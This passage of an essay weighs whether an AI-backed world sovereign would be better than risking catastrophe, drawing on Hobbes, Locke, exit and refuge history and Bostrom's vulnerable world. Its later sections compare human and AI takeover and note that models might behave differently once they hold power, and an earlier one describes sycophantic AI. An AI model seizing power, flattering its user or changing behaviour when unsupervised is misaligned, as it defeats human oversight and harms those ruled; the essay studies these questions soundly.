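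Herd answers that an AI clever enough to run the world would know when it was flattering, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked. He admits that present AI is highly sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it praised users too much. Nobody had asked for the excessive praise, and OpenAI thought that training on users' approval had contributed to it. OpenAI could correct the fault because outsiders complained and it risked losing customers. A ruler's private AI adviser would have only one user, who might like the flattery and leave it uncorrected.

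Even an honest AI adviser would have a great deal of influence. If a ruler spends decades discussing his values with an AI that argues better than anyone he has met, his final values will depend heavily on how its makers trained it. One reader of the debate compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces difficulty only when he wants to. The ruler might become wise, but people usually grow up because other people refuse them things.

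### Experiments on power

Some psychological findings on how power changes people help Herd. *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen, 2009) found that people with power became more aggressive if they felt incompetent, and that raising their self-worth removed the effect. *Relationship Orientation as a Moderator of the Effects of Social Power* (Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh, 2001) found that power made people who cared about others behave more responsibly, and made people who kept track of favours more selfish. This fits the view that power brings out tendencies people already have.

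Other experiments support cousin_it. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom to choose took more at the group's expense. Leaders who had scored well on a measure of honesty took less at first, but their restraint did not last.

The most relevant study is *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (2010), by Jon Maner and Nicole Mead. When leaders thought they could lose their position, those who liked dominating others hid useful information from their group and shut out its most skilled members. They did not do this when their position was safe, as Herd would predict, or when their group was competing against another group. A ruler of the whole world would have a safe position but no outside competitor.

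These experiments can't settle what such a ruler would do. The leaders were mostly students who held a little power over strangers for about an hour, with small sums at stake, in a building run by someone else. They knew that researchers were recording their choices and that they would soon lose their power. Researchers have also failed to replicate some well-known findings in this field, such as the claim that standing in a confident pose changes a person's hormones. At most, the experiments suggest how small changes in power and security influence people. They show that fear is one cause of bad leadership, but not that removing it would be enough to keep an absolute ruler good for centuries.

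### One ruler or forty

We can see what Herd's range of 1 to 10 per cent would mean for a ruler who never dies by comparing 1,000 years under one man with 1,000 years under 40 rulers who reign for 25 years each. We assume that any given ruler has a 5 per cent chance of being horrible and that no ruler's character changes.

| Invented example | 40 rulers in turn | One ruler for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
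| Chance of at least one horrible ruler | 87% | 5% |
| Average number of years under horrible rulers | 50 | 50 |
| Length of one horrible reign | 25 years | 1,000 years |

The average is the same, and a Hobbesian could fairly point out that a single ruler gives people a 95 per cent chance of avoiding horrible rule altogether. But if he does turn out to be horrible, they lose the chance to recover. After a horrible reign of 25 years, the survivors can rebuild, warn their children and perhaps limit the next king's powers. If Herd is right that security improves most rulers, the single ruler is a better bet than the table suggests. If Bendahan's leaders are a better guide, the 5 per cent chance of horrible rule would grow with every century he stayed in power.

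## Exit and refuge, and their loss under a global ruler

Anyone who gets out of the country during a horrible 25-year reign spends less than 25 years under it. Exit is a subject's real ability to leave a ruler's reach, and a refuge is a place beyond that reach that will take him in.

In May 1939 the liner *St. Louis* left Hamburg with 937 passengers, nearly all of them Jews. The German government let them leave, but Cuba admitted only 28, the United States and Canada admitted none, and the ship returned to Europe. Britain took 288 passengers, all but one of whom survived the war. About 620 landed in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, and 254 of them died in the Holocaust.

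These passengers had the legal right to leave and the means to do it, but most of them found no safe refuge. North Koreans have a refuge, since South Korea gives them citizenship if they reach it, but their own government forbids them to go. To save himself by leaving, a person needs the right to leave (or the luck to escape without it), the means and a refuge. The chance of leaving may also protect those who stay, because a ruler may treat his subjects better in order to keep them, but he may instead be pleased to lose the discontented. Step 4 of the objection concerns those who stay, since it counts possible departure among the restraints on past rulers.

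### Locke and Hobbes on leaving a government

Locke argued against Filmer by pointing out that people leave their rulers. In section 115 he says that if subjects inherited a duty to obey and could not withdraw from it, the whole world would have been a single monarchy. Instead people kept breaking away and founding new commonwealths, "as long as there was room enough". In section 118 he adds that a child is born a subject of no country and may choose one when he grows up.

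In Locke's account, an adult's freedom to leave a country depends on how he consented to its government. Anyone who owns land there, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads tacitly consents to obey its laws while he does so. A landowner who has consented only tacitly may give up his land, which stays under the old government, and join another commonwealth or start a new one with others in any empty place they can find. But a person who has consented expressly is "perpetually and indispensably obliged" to remain a subject, unless the government collapses or publicly casts him out.

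Under this rule, a government could lawfully forbid anyone who had sworn allegiance to leave. Sworn subjects are also freed if their ruler betrays his trust, but they may have to fight him over whether he has done so, whereas a lodger can just leave. Locke's empty places have also almost disappeared, since states now claim nearly all the land on Earth outside part of Antarctica and a patch of desert between Egypt and Sudan.

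Hobbes gives subjects no general right to leave. He lists the choice of where to live among the liberties that people have only because no law regulates them. A banished man is not a subject during his banishment, but a man who travels with his sovereign's permission still is. People too few to defend themselves may flee or surrender in time of danger, as each thinks best. A captive kept in prison or chains has promised nothing, so he may escape "by any means whatsoever".

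The rule about captives raises the awkward question of whether a ruler who walls in a whole country makes captives of his subjects. Hobbes defines liberty as the absence of external obstacles to motion, and says that a creature shut in by walls is not free to go further. He was thinking of cells, and would probably have answered that a man who can walk about his own city is no prisoner. That answer is less convincing the more closely the ruler tracks the man's movements.

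### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, who left Nazi Germany as a young man and later helped refugees escape from France, introduced the modern terms for this subject. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he distinguishes two responses to a firm or state that is getting worse. People can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and complain, which he calls voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work.

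Hirschman was puzzled by the Nigerian railways, which lost much of their trade to lorries yet hardly improved. Public money covered their losses, and the customers most likely to demand better service had left. Exit therefore disciplines an organisation only if it needs the customers or money it loses; otherwise, it may even welcome the departure of its critics.

*Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman 1978) applied these ideas to governments. Among the Nambikuara of Brazil, families left a chief who was too demanding or could not find enough food, and joined another band. As long as people could leave easily, no chief could turn a band into a state. But spare land does not always make people free. Where lords could hold their workers by force, it gave them a reason to impose slavery, since free workers would have left.

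Eighteenth-century writers hoped that exit would restrain kings too. Montesquieu thought the bill of exchange, which let merchants move wealth abroad invisibly, had forced princes to govern more wisely than they intended. Adam Smith observed that a landowner is tied to his country, but an owner of capital can move his capital elsewhere to avoid a burdensome tax. The French minister Turgot expected European governments to become more just because America welcomed the people they oppressed. Hirschman agrees that capital flight sometimes punishes arbitrary rule, but he thinks the rich also use it to stop governments from taxing their privileges or helping the poor.

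Gehlbach formalizes this restraint in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*. Leaders can prevent a damaging departure by changing their policy, and voice gives members a share of the surplus created when they stay. In this model, a ruler who loses nothing when people leave has no such surplus to share.

The effects on people left behind can also take a long time to appear. Many European countries extended the vote in the nineteenth century while millions of their people were emigrating. Hirschman suggests that the two were connected, because governments could more safely give rights to those who remained once many of the most discontented had gone. *Exit and Voice*, which covers Germany from 1848 to 1933, points to a more harmful effect. More than a million Germans left for the United States within five years of the failed revolutions of 1848. Places that lost more people in those years later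 gave a larger share of their votes to the Nazi Party, while earlier and later waves of emigration, which had economic causes, had no comparable effect. The link is uncertain because so much happened in the intervening 80 years, but it fits the idea that a country can suffer from losing its reformers.

### East Germany before and after the Wall

East Germany shows how emigration falls when a ruler suddenly takes exit away. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, report that 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, about 15 per cent of the 1949 population. That is about 225,000 a year. From 1962, the year after the Berlin Wall went up, until 1988, the government let out an average of about 25,000 a year. Refuge was still available, since West Germany gave citizenship to any East German who arrived.

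For a time, the departures restrained the government. About 120,000 people left East Germany in the first four months of 1953. In early June, Soviet leaders alarmed by these losses told its government to slow the collectivisation of farms and ease its pressure on churches and private businesses. The concessions came too late to prevent a workers' uprising that month, and the government had not cut the workers' quotas. Soviet tanks put down the uprising.

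In the long run the East German government preferred a wall to reform. Hirschman compares East Germany with Ireland, which was losing people at a similar rate in the late 1950s, about 15 of every 1,000 each year. In 1958 Irish politicians adopted a plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open whether the plan worked or Britain had fewer jobs to offer. Ireland had to compete for its people because it was not prepared to lock them in. In East Germany, a better refuge made the government harsher. According to *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners* (2020), East Germany imprisoned more people for trying to cross the border as opportunities in the West improved.

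The government also learned to choose who left. Michel and colleagues examined a random sample of 540 files on East Berliners who had asked to emigrate, with applications open at some point in the 1980s. Active opponents were more likely than others to get permission. They were also more likely to be watched or imprisoned for asking, which discouraged people from feigning opposition to get out. Leaving was easier for pensioners and harder for professionals. Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, asked his colleagues why political prisoners should sit in his jails eating the state's food when they could leave.

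In 1984 the government let out tens of thousands of people at once to rid itself of troublemakers. Opposition groups lost so many members that some could not function for a while. But the departures showed everyone else that leaving was possible. Applications to leave multiplied, and the number of people prosecuted each year for trying to cross the border illegally rose from about 5,000 before the wave to more than 13,000 after it.

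Exit finally helped bring the government down in 1989, when Hungary opened its border with Austria and tens of thousands of East Germans escaped that way. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, found that flight and protest, which had usually been alternatives, now reinforced each other. In Leipzig, some demonstrators shouted "We want out" and others replied "We're staying here", which activists later told Hirschman also meant "You won't get rid of us".

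A Hobbesian could take some comfort from this, since people who cannot leave have more reason to improve the place they live in. Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that limited opportunities for exit help people to act together, and criticises theorists who think power comes only from being able to leave easily. But confinement does not make protest safe. East Germans spent 28 years behind the Wall, and their protests succeeded only after it had stopped holding them in. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule.

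### Flight from Louis XIV and from the valley kingdoms

About 200,000 Huguenots, perhaps a quarter of France's Protestants, left the country after Louis XIV's decree against them in 1685. They had the means to leave and somewhere to go, but no legal right to emigrate, and Louis sent men caught at the border to row in his galleys. Within weeks of the decree, the ruler of Brandenburg, whose lands had still not recovered from the Thirty Years War, offered the refugees land, tax relief and their own churches. About 20,000 went there.

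Leaving saved the exiles but did little for the Protestants who stayed. In 1689 Louis's own military engineer, Vauban, urged him to invite the exiles back, pointing out that thousands of good sailors and soldiers had joined France's enemies. Louis refused. He cared more about religious unity than about these losses, which the largest state in western Europe could absorb. French Protestants waited until 1787 for legal recognition.

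Some people escaped states without crossing a border. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James C. Scott describes an upland region of about 2.5 million square kilometres, stretching from Vietnam to north-eastern India, where about 100 million people now live. He argues that many of them descend from people who fled the taxes, conscription and slavery of the valley kingdoms. They grew root crops, which tax collectors could not easily find or carry off, and they moved their fields often. Valley kings had plenty of land but few people, so a king who demanded too much could lose the subjects he depended on. Many kings responded by raiding for captives instead of easing their demands.

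The historian Victor Lieberman replied in 2010 that Scott overstates how much of hill life was a response to states. People in the interior of Borneo lived in similar ways although they had no powerful kingdom nearby to escape. Hill peoples also left few written records, so historians can rarely tell whether a group fled from the valleys or had always lived in the hills. Some hill societies kept slaves, so people who escaped a king by going there were not always safe from others. But even if only a minority of hill people were fugitives, the hills were still available to those who wanted to flee.

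Scott says his account stops applying after about 1950, because roads, railways, telephones and aircraft let governments reach the hills. The people living there lost their refuge without having moved.

### A prison as large as the world

Edward Gibbon wrote in *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776) that because the Roman Empire filled the known world, that world became "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies. In the Europe of his own day, by contrast, a tyrant's victim could easily cross a border, make a new fortune and complain in safety. Gibbon also describes a Roman knight who tried to flee to the Parthians, Rome's eastern rivals, under the emperor Tiberius. Officials stopped him near Sicily, but Tiberius, though usually suspicious, did not bother to punish him. Gibbon infers that nobody thought others could escape by following the knight's example.

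Gibbon exaggerates a little, because it was possible to live outside the empire. In 449 the Roman envoy Priscus met a Greek merchant at the camp of Attila the Hun. The man had arrived as a captive but chose to stay after winning his freedom. He complained to Priscus about Roman taxes and corrupt courts. Under a world state, nobody could choose to live outside its rule as he did.

Although Immanuel Kant wanted to end war, he opposed such a state in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred separate states, even at risk of war with each other, to one power that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as a government grows, and that a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He favored a federation of free states. He also held that a foreigner has a right to visit other countries without hostile treatment. In his view, a country may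 turn a foreigner away only if this will not destroy him, so the countries that refused the *St. Louis* did wrong by his standard.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American political philosopher John Rawls follows Kant in expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by regions fighting for their freedom. He also says that even a decent undemocratic society must let its members emigrate, but he allows every people to limit immigration. His theory therefore protects the right to leave but doesn't guarantee that another country will take the emigrants in. Rawls thinks this would matter little in a just world, where persecution, famine and the other main causes of flight would have disappeared.

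In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that a world state will form because war becomes more destructive as weapons improve, and because people and states keep struggling until others recognise them as equals. He thinks only a common authority with a monopoly on legitimate organised force could resolve both problems, though it would not need a single world army or control over local culture and politics. He answers the fear of despotism partly by noting that under anarchy powerful states can already kill foreigners without answering to them. He also argues that a despotic world state would not last, since the people it refused to recognise would keep resisting it.

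Kant, Rawls and Wendt disagree about whether a world state is desirable, but all of them expect a bad one to be unstable. Kant thinks distance would weaken its laws, while Rawls and Wendt think the state would face resistance. A ruler could use AI officials to enforce laws in distant regions and machines instead of soldiers to put down resistance. Kant's argument against a world monarchy would then be too optimistic, because the despotism he feared would no longer end in anarchy.

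### How far an AI-backed sovereign could reach

An AI-backed sovereign who ruled only one country would leave the rest of the world as a refuge. He might even let people leave more freely than earlier tyrants did. East Germany built its wall because it was losing workers it needed, and a ruler whose machines did the work would not have that reason. But if he lost nothing when people left, he would also have no reason to treat people better to keep them, so those who stayed would lose the protection that the threat of exit once gave them.

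Refugees might find fewer countries willing to accept them. Brandenburg wanted the Huguenots' skills, but if machines also did most of the work abroad, refugees would depend on their hosts' generosity, as the passengers of the *St. Louis* did.

A ruler's reach can also extend beyond his borders. Michel and colleagues cite Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, which counted 735 incidents of governments pursuing people abroad between 2014 and 2021. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghurs, members of a persecuted Muslim minority, back to China. Other countries had offered to take them, but Thai officials feared that China would retaliate. A ruler can therefore deprive people of refuge without governing the whole world, if no other government dares to refuse him.

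Under a global sovereign there is, by definition, no refuge. The case is less clear for a global authority with power only over AI. If separate states still made the other laws, people could move away from a cruel government, a state religion or a ruinous tax. But they could not move away from the authority itself, and if its machines were stronger than every army, they would have to trust it not to extend its power beyond AI.

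#### Hiding places

People who cannot leave a ruler's territory can sometimes hide in it. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, more than 25,000 Jews went into hiding and about two thirds of them survived. They needed false papers, somebody to bring them food and neighbours who kept quiet, and they relied on the police being unable to search every house.

Daniela Klette, a former member of the West German terrorist group Red Army Faction, hid from the police for more than 30 years while living in Berlin under a false name. In 2023 a journalist ran old photographs of her through a commercial face-recognition service and in about half an hour found recent pictures of her at a dance group. Police arrested her a few months later. The same method would also work against a dissident.

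A small improvement in surveillance can make a large difference to someone in hiding, because he has to avoid it every day. If his chance of being discovered is 1 in 10,000 each day, he has a 96 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year. If the daily chance rises to 1 in 100, his chance of staying hidden for a year falls to less than 3 per cent.

As of late 2026, a person can still avoid such systems by keeping away from cameras and phones, though this makes ordinary life very hard. Klette was found through photographs on the internet that a more careful fugitive would not have posed for. But no foreign border would stop a global ruler's search, and he could keep looking for as long as the fugitive lived. Protecting people from dangerous AI would give him a respectable reason to search everywhere, and a search that found secret laboratories would also find dissidents.

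### Was exit ever much protection?

Defenders of a single ruler can reply that exit has always helped the mobile few more than everyone else. To see how far this is true, suppose 100 people each produce 100 a year, however heavily the ruler taxes them. Ten are engineers, who will leave if he takes more than 40 a year from each of them. The other 90 are farmers, who find moving harder and will leave only if he takes more than 80.

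| What the ruler takes (invented example) | Engineers | Each farmer keeps | Ruler collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from everyone | Stay | 60 | 4,000 |
| 80 from everyone | Leave | 20 | 7,200 |
| 40 from engineers, 80 from farmers | Stay | 20 | 7,600 |

The ruler does best by treating the two groups differently, and then the engineers' ability to leave doesn't protect the farmers. Even if the law makes him tax everyone equally, he gains by taxing the farmers heavily and letting the engineers leave, unless engineers make up more than half the population or produce much more than farmers do. The reply is therefore right about much of the restraint that exit puts on rulers.

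This argument is less convincing about escape itself. In 2017 more than 700,000 Rohingya, most of them poor, fled massacres in Myanmar for Bangladesh, many on foot. Engineers' ability to move abroad would have helped them little, but they benefited greatly from having a border they could cross.

Separate governments give a refugee some chance of escape even when most borders are closed, because he needs only one country to admit him. This answers a different reply, that closed borders already leave people without refuge. If each of 190 countries had an independent 2 per cent chance of admitting him, the chance that at least one would do so is about 98 per cent. In practice these decisions are not independent. When 32 countries met at Évian in France in July 1938 to discuss Jewish refugees, almost all of them explained why they could not take many more, since each government feared that generosity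 would bring it everyone the others refused. But governments can also change their minds separately, as Britain did for 288 of the passengers on the *St. Louis*. A refugee may still find every border closed, but under a global ruler he would have no other government to ask.

The Hobbesian side can add that anarchy among states causes many people to flee. The UN's refugee agency counted about 123 million displaced people at the end of 2024, many of them driven out by war. A world ruler who ended war would greatly reduce the number who need refuge, though those who still needed it would be the people he was persecuting.

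Finally, a world government could leave its regions to govern themselves, as Wendt expects, and let people move between them. Exit inside one country has helped many people. Between about 1910 and 1970, some 6 million Black Americans left the segregated South for other parts of the United States. Southern employers who needed their labour tried to keep them, sometimes by offering better pay and sometimes by obstructing recruiters. Macon, Georgia, demanded $25,000 for a recruiter's licence. By the 1960s machines picked most of the cotton, and in 1962 segregationists gave Black southerners one-way bus tickets to the North, partly to embarrass northern liberals.

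Moving to another region of the same country protects people only while the central government lets that region shelter them. In 1850 Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act, which required officials in the free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Boston and Philadelphia became much less safe, and thousands of people went on to Canada, where American law did not apply. A world government could promise never to pass such a law, but if it broke that promise, people would have no other country to flee to.

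## Weighing a possible tyranny against a possible catastrophe

Locke argues that one man who commands 100,000 is more dangerous than 100,000 men who act separately. This holds only if the harm each man can do alone is limited. If any one of them could kill everybody, the first to do so would do as much harm as the worst king. So a Hobbesian can grant that rulers have been far more dangerous than private enemies, and reply that technology may give a private enemy the power to kill everyone. This is the best Hobbesian reply, because it does not assume that the ruler is kind or depends on his subjects.

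### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. It was luck that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

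His argument has four steps.

1. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they change how the world is governed.
2. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
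3. Stopping all technology is unrealistic, and no programme of persuasion would change the minds of all those few.
4. So general protection would require extremely effective policing inside states and an effective authority over them.

Step 1 is the hypothesis itself, which Bostrom leaves open, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. He chose a standard well short of extinction because he thinks even sceptics of surveillance would accept more of it to prevent disasters of that size.

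The last part of step 2 is hard to deny. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, that is about 8,000 people, and threats of punishment would not deter them. If each of them made one attempt with a weapon that could kill everybody, the police would have to stop all but about one in 800,000 attempts to give humanity a 99 per cent chance of survival. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which sought weapons of mass destruction, shows that such people sometimes have money and scientists. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, so it had the will to kill but lacked the means to do so on a larger scale.

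For step 3, Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one person with the deadliest weapons would be enough to do it. He does favour narrower measures, such as vetting laboratory staff, letting only a few closely monitored firms make synthetic DNA, and developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. These would help against some threats and gain time against others.

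To illustrate step 4, Bostrom imagines that everyone must wear a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

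A single state that declined to watch its citizens could endanger all the others, so Bostrom adds an authority able to compel states. *Leviathan* lacks his premise that anarchy among states could be as ruinous as anarchy among people. But the power to watch citizens and the power to compel states would not help equally against every danger.

| Danger | Bostrom's example | Would close policing help? | Would a global authority help? |
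|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass and batteries | Yes | Yes, where a state refuses to police |
| States gain by striking first | Nuclear forces that cannot survive a first attack | Little, and it might make matters worse | Yes |
| Many small harms add up | A much worse form of global warming | Usually unnecessary | Yes |
| Everyone misjudges a new technology | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Hardly | Hardly |

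Bostrom does not say whether the world should build either power. He warns that close surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because if a bad ideology or faction captured it, people might never get to try an alternative. His argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to prevent devastation, which is much less than Hobbes gave the sovereign. But a single superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would meet the argument's requirements, and that is close to Hobbes's sovereignty by conquest.

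### Can defences keep up?

Bostrom fears people who want destruction, but Seth Herd's scenario requires only people who want to win. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway*, Herd argues that the most vicious win, because decent people hesitate to risk mass killing while somebody worse gives the order. In his 2026 debate with cousin_it, he compares advanced AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. An ordinary gun gives its owner a fixed amount of force, whereas an AI that can improve itself and invent weapons gives its owner more over time. Herd thinks wide access to today's models may make the world safer, and he objects to it only once AI could take over the world or quickly build something that could.

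Defenders would then need an answer to every weapon such systems could invent. Suppose there are 20 kinds, and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of finding an answer to each in time. The chance that they find all 20 is only about 36 per cent. Herd thinks that preventing the attacks instead would require closely monitoring computers and factories everywhere, and whoever did the monitoring would hold the concentrated power that wide access was meant to avoid.

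Cousin_it answers that defences advance too. If an AI in one basement designs a virus, an AI in another can design a cure. Police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and a government's AI can block a cyberattack. Larger weapons, such as nuclear bombs, are easier for a powerful state to detect. The power needed to threaten the whole world therefore rises as the world gets stronger. He thinks ordinary people would use their AI mainly for self-reliance and small acts of resistance to the powerful.

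Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives reasons to take both sides seriously. He asks whether anyone will discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether a procedure qualifies depends on what defences already exist. A germ that would kill most of one population may not harm another that is immune, and a missile shield makes more difference if it is built before the missiles. This supports cousin_it. But Nielsen thinks some recipes might be extremely hard to defend against in any conditions, and gives self-replicating machines as a plausible example. He expects that people will eventually discover recipes for ruin if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence will make this happen sooner, though he admits he does not argue for this in detail.

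Defenders also need time to put a defence in place. In January 2020, Moderna and American government scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Testing and authorising it took until December, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. AI can speed up the design of a cure far more easily than its manufacture and delivery. An attacker who uses a contagious germ avoids this delay because the victims spread it.

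Cousin_it concedes that somebody might invent a device in their basement that nobody could counter. He gives this less weight because he thinks overlords are a much more certain danger.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents could already get into a company's systems. But defenders can use similar models to find and repair flaws, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. This part of the argument depends on the answer. Private individuals remain the small threat that Locke compared to polecats only if defence keeps up in every field where one person could otherwise kill billions.

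### An invented comparison

Suppose that without a sovereign, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 per cent a year for a century, after which defences catch up. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Suppose also that a sovereign has a 20 per cent chance of being predatory. If predatory rule lasts 20 years on average, the expected length of tyranny is 0.2 × 20 = 4 years. If it lasts 1,000 years, which AI might make possible, the expected length is 200 years.

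We can compare these figures by measuring both harms in good years lost, for now counting a year under a predatory ruler as wholly lost. A sovereign who prevents every catastrophe is then worth having if 39 per cent of the good years lost in a catastrophe is more than the expected years of tyranny. With four expected years of tyranny, the catastrophe would have to destroy more than 10 good years. A sovereign who only halves the yearly risk lowers the chance of catastrophe over the century from 39 to 22 per cent, so the catastrophe would have to destroy many more.

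| Invented example | Tyranny lasts 20 years | Tyranny lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years of tyranny | 4 | 200 |
| Good years a catastrophe must cost if the sovereign prevents all of them | about 10 | about 510 |
| Good years a catastrophe must cost if he halves the yearly risk | about 23 | about 1,160 |

A catastrophe that only just met Bostrom's standard would not be bad enough to justify the risk of tyranny in the lower two rows. If it killed 15 per cent of people and each lost 40 years of life, the average loss would be about 6 good years per person, less than every figure in those rows. But if a predatory ruler destroyed only half the value of each year, those figures would halve. The first would fall to 5, so a sovereign who prevented every catastrophe and could not last long would be narrowly worth having.

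Nobody knows the yearly risk, even for dangers people have lived with for decades. Bostrom notes that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and one in two, while scholars such as Kenneth Waltz think nuclear war has always been very unlikely.

A sovereign may fail to prevent a catastrophe for several reasons. Other powers may fight to stop his rise. If installing him carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe as large as the one he is meant to prevent, and he then halves the yearly risk, the total chance falls only from 39 to about 30 per cent. He may also lose control of his own AI, and he cannot prevent a disaster that comes from honest error. A world ruler with the same scientists would have made the same mistake the Americans made in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons and it yielded 15 because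 they had misjudged one of the ingredients.

The sovereign's failure rate matters even more if the danger never ends. At 0.5 per cent a year, a catastrophe within 1,000 years is about 99 per cent likely. If the sovereign halves the yearly risk, it is still 92 per cent likely, so he mostly delays it. The average wait rises from 200 years to 400. Ending the danger altogether would be far more valuable over 1,000 years than over a century, but a sovereign who only reduced it might leave people with a long tyranny followed by the catastrophe.

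### Is permanent tyranny worse than extinction?

If the catastrophe is extinction and the tyranny lasts as long as humanity would otherwise have survived, both harms last equally long, so the comparison depends on how bad the tyranny is. Using the same probabilities as before, we can calculate what share of life's value a predatory ruler could destroy before people would be better off, on average, without a sovereign. A share above 100 per cent means life under him is worse than no life at all.

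| Effect on the yearly risk (invented example) | Chance of extinction in the century | Share of life's value he could destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Ends it | 0% | 197% |
| Halves it | 22% | 111% |
| Cuts it by a quarter | 31% | 59% |

A sovereign who halves the risk is worth having as long as permanent tyranny is no worse than extinction. One who cuts it by a quarter is worth having only if a predatory ruler would leave his subjects more than 41 per cent of what makes life good.

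Hobbes and Locke both thought a life could be worse than death. In *De Homine* (1658), Hobbes calls death the greatest of evils but adds that people may count it among the goods if their pain is great enough and they see no quick end to it. Locke says in section 23 of the *Second Treatise* that a slave who finds "the hardship of his slavery outweigh the value of his life" can bring about his own death by resisting his master. An AI-backed sovereign might be able to prevent its subjects from bringing about their own deaths in this way.

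Most people under most tyrants have still wanted to go on living. They have had friends, children and work they cared about, and many outlived the regime. A tyranny that looks permanent may also end for reasons nobody foresaw, whereas extinction is irreversible. Extinction would also prevent the birth of all future people, who might have outnumbered the living many times over.

That last consideration depends on a dispute about the ethics of population. Some philosophers think it is bad to create a miserable person but not bad to leave a happy one uncreated. On their view, extinction mainly harms the people alive at the time, while miserable people would keep being born under a lasting tyranny. Permanent tyranny could then be worse than extinction even if only a minority of each generation led miserable lives.

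The worst rulers also have a large effect on an average, even when they are unlikely. Suppose a permanent predatory ruler has a 95 per cent chance of leaving each life half as good as it would have been, a score of 0.5, and a 5 per cent chance of being a sadist who makes each life worth −10. The average is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.025, slightly worse than extinction, which scores 0, although 19 rulers in 20 would leave people with lives worth living. If the sadist scores −9 instead, the average is slightly better than extinction, and nobody has a reliable way to choose between such figures.

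Bostrom also defines a stricter version of his hypothesis, in which the outcome to avoid is either extinction or the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. By that definition, a sovereign who permanently imposed a bad enough order would cause one of the catastrophes that people created him to prevent.

### A human ruler or an AI ruler

A sovereign might prevent a takeover by AI itself. Such a takeover could mean extinction, but it could also mean rule by a machine, which raises the question of whether a human ruler would treat people better. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) tentatively suggests that a human ruler might treat them worse. He expects future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. People fall far short of their own standards, while current models are more patient, honest and selfless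 than people. Developers can also choose training data that encourages good conduct, whereas Davidson thinks evolution and experience have often rewarded people for selfishness. But Forethought, which published his note, acknowledges that later models will receive much more training to do profitable work, which could make them less nice.

An AI or a person who seizes power will not be typical, however. An AI takeover suggests that the developers failed to give the AI the values they wanted, so its aims may be alien to people, while a human takeover suggests that the ruler is unusually ruthless, narcissistic or manipulative. Suppose nine AI systems in ten have good values, but a bad one is 50 times as likely to seize power. Bad ones would then carry out about 85 per cent of takeovers. One contributor to the discussion of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* thinks adjusting for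 this effect may matter more for AI, since people know much less about what its values will be than about the range of human values.

A reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several researchers had already concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. A commenter on *A question I was thinking about the other evening* considers the risk of extinction separately from the risk of a miserable future. The commenter thinks AI is more likely than human rulers to kill everyone, but that the future would probably be nice if it didn't, whereas many human rulers have been comfortable living in luxury among miserable subjects.

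Davidson's comparison weakens the Hobbesian case only for an AI takeover that people would survive. If the takeover would kill everyone, a bad human ruler is still the smaller danger unless his rule would be worse than extinction. Davidson's conclusion also relies on how models behave now, while humans supervise them and they hold little power. Their behavior may change once they gain power, as may the behavior of people who seem kind before they rule.

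### Choosing without reliable odds

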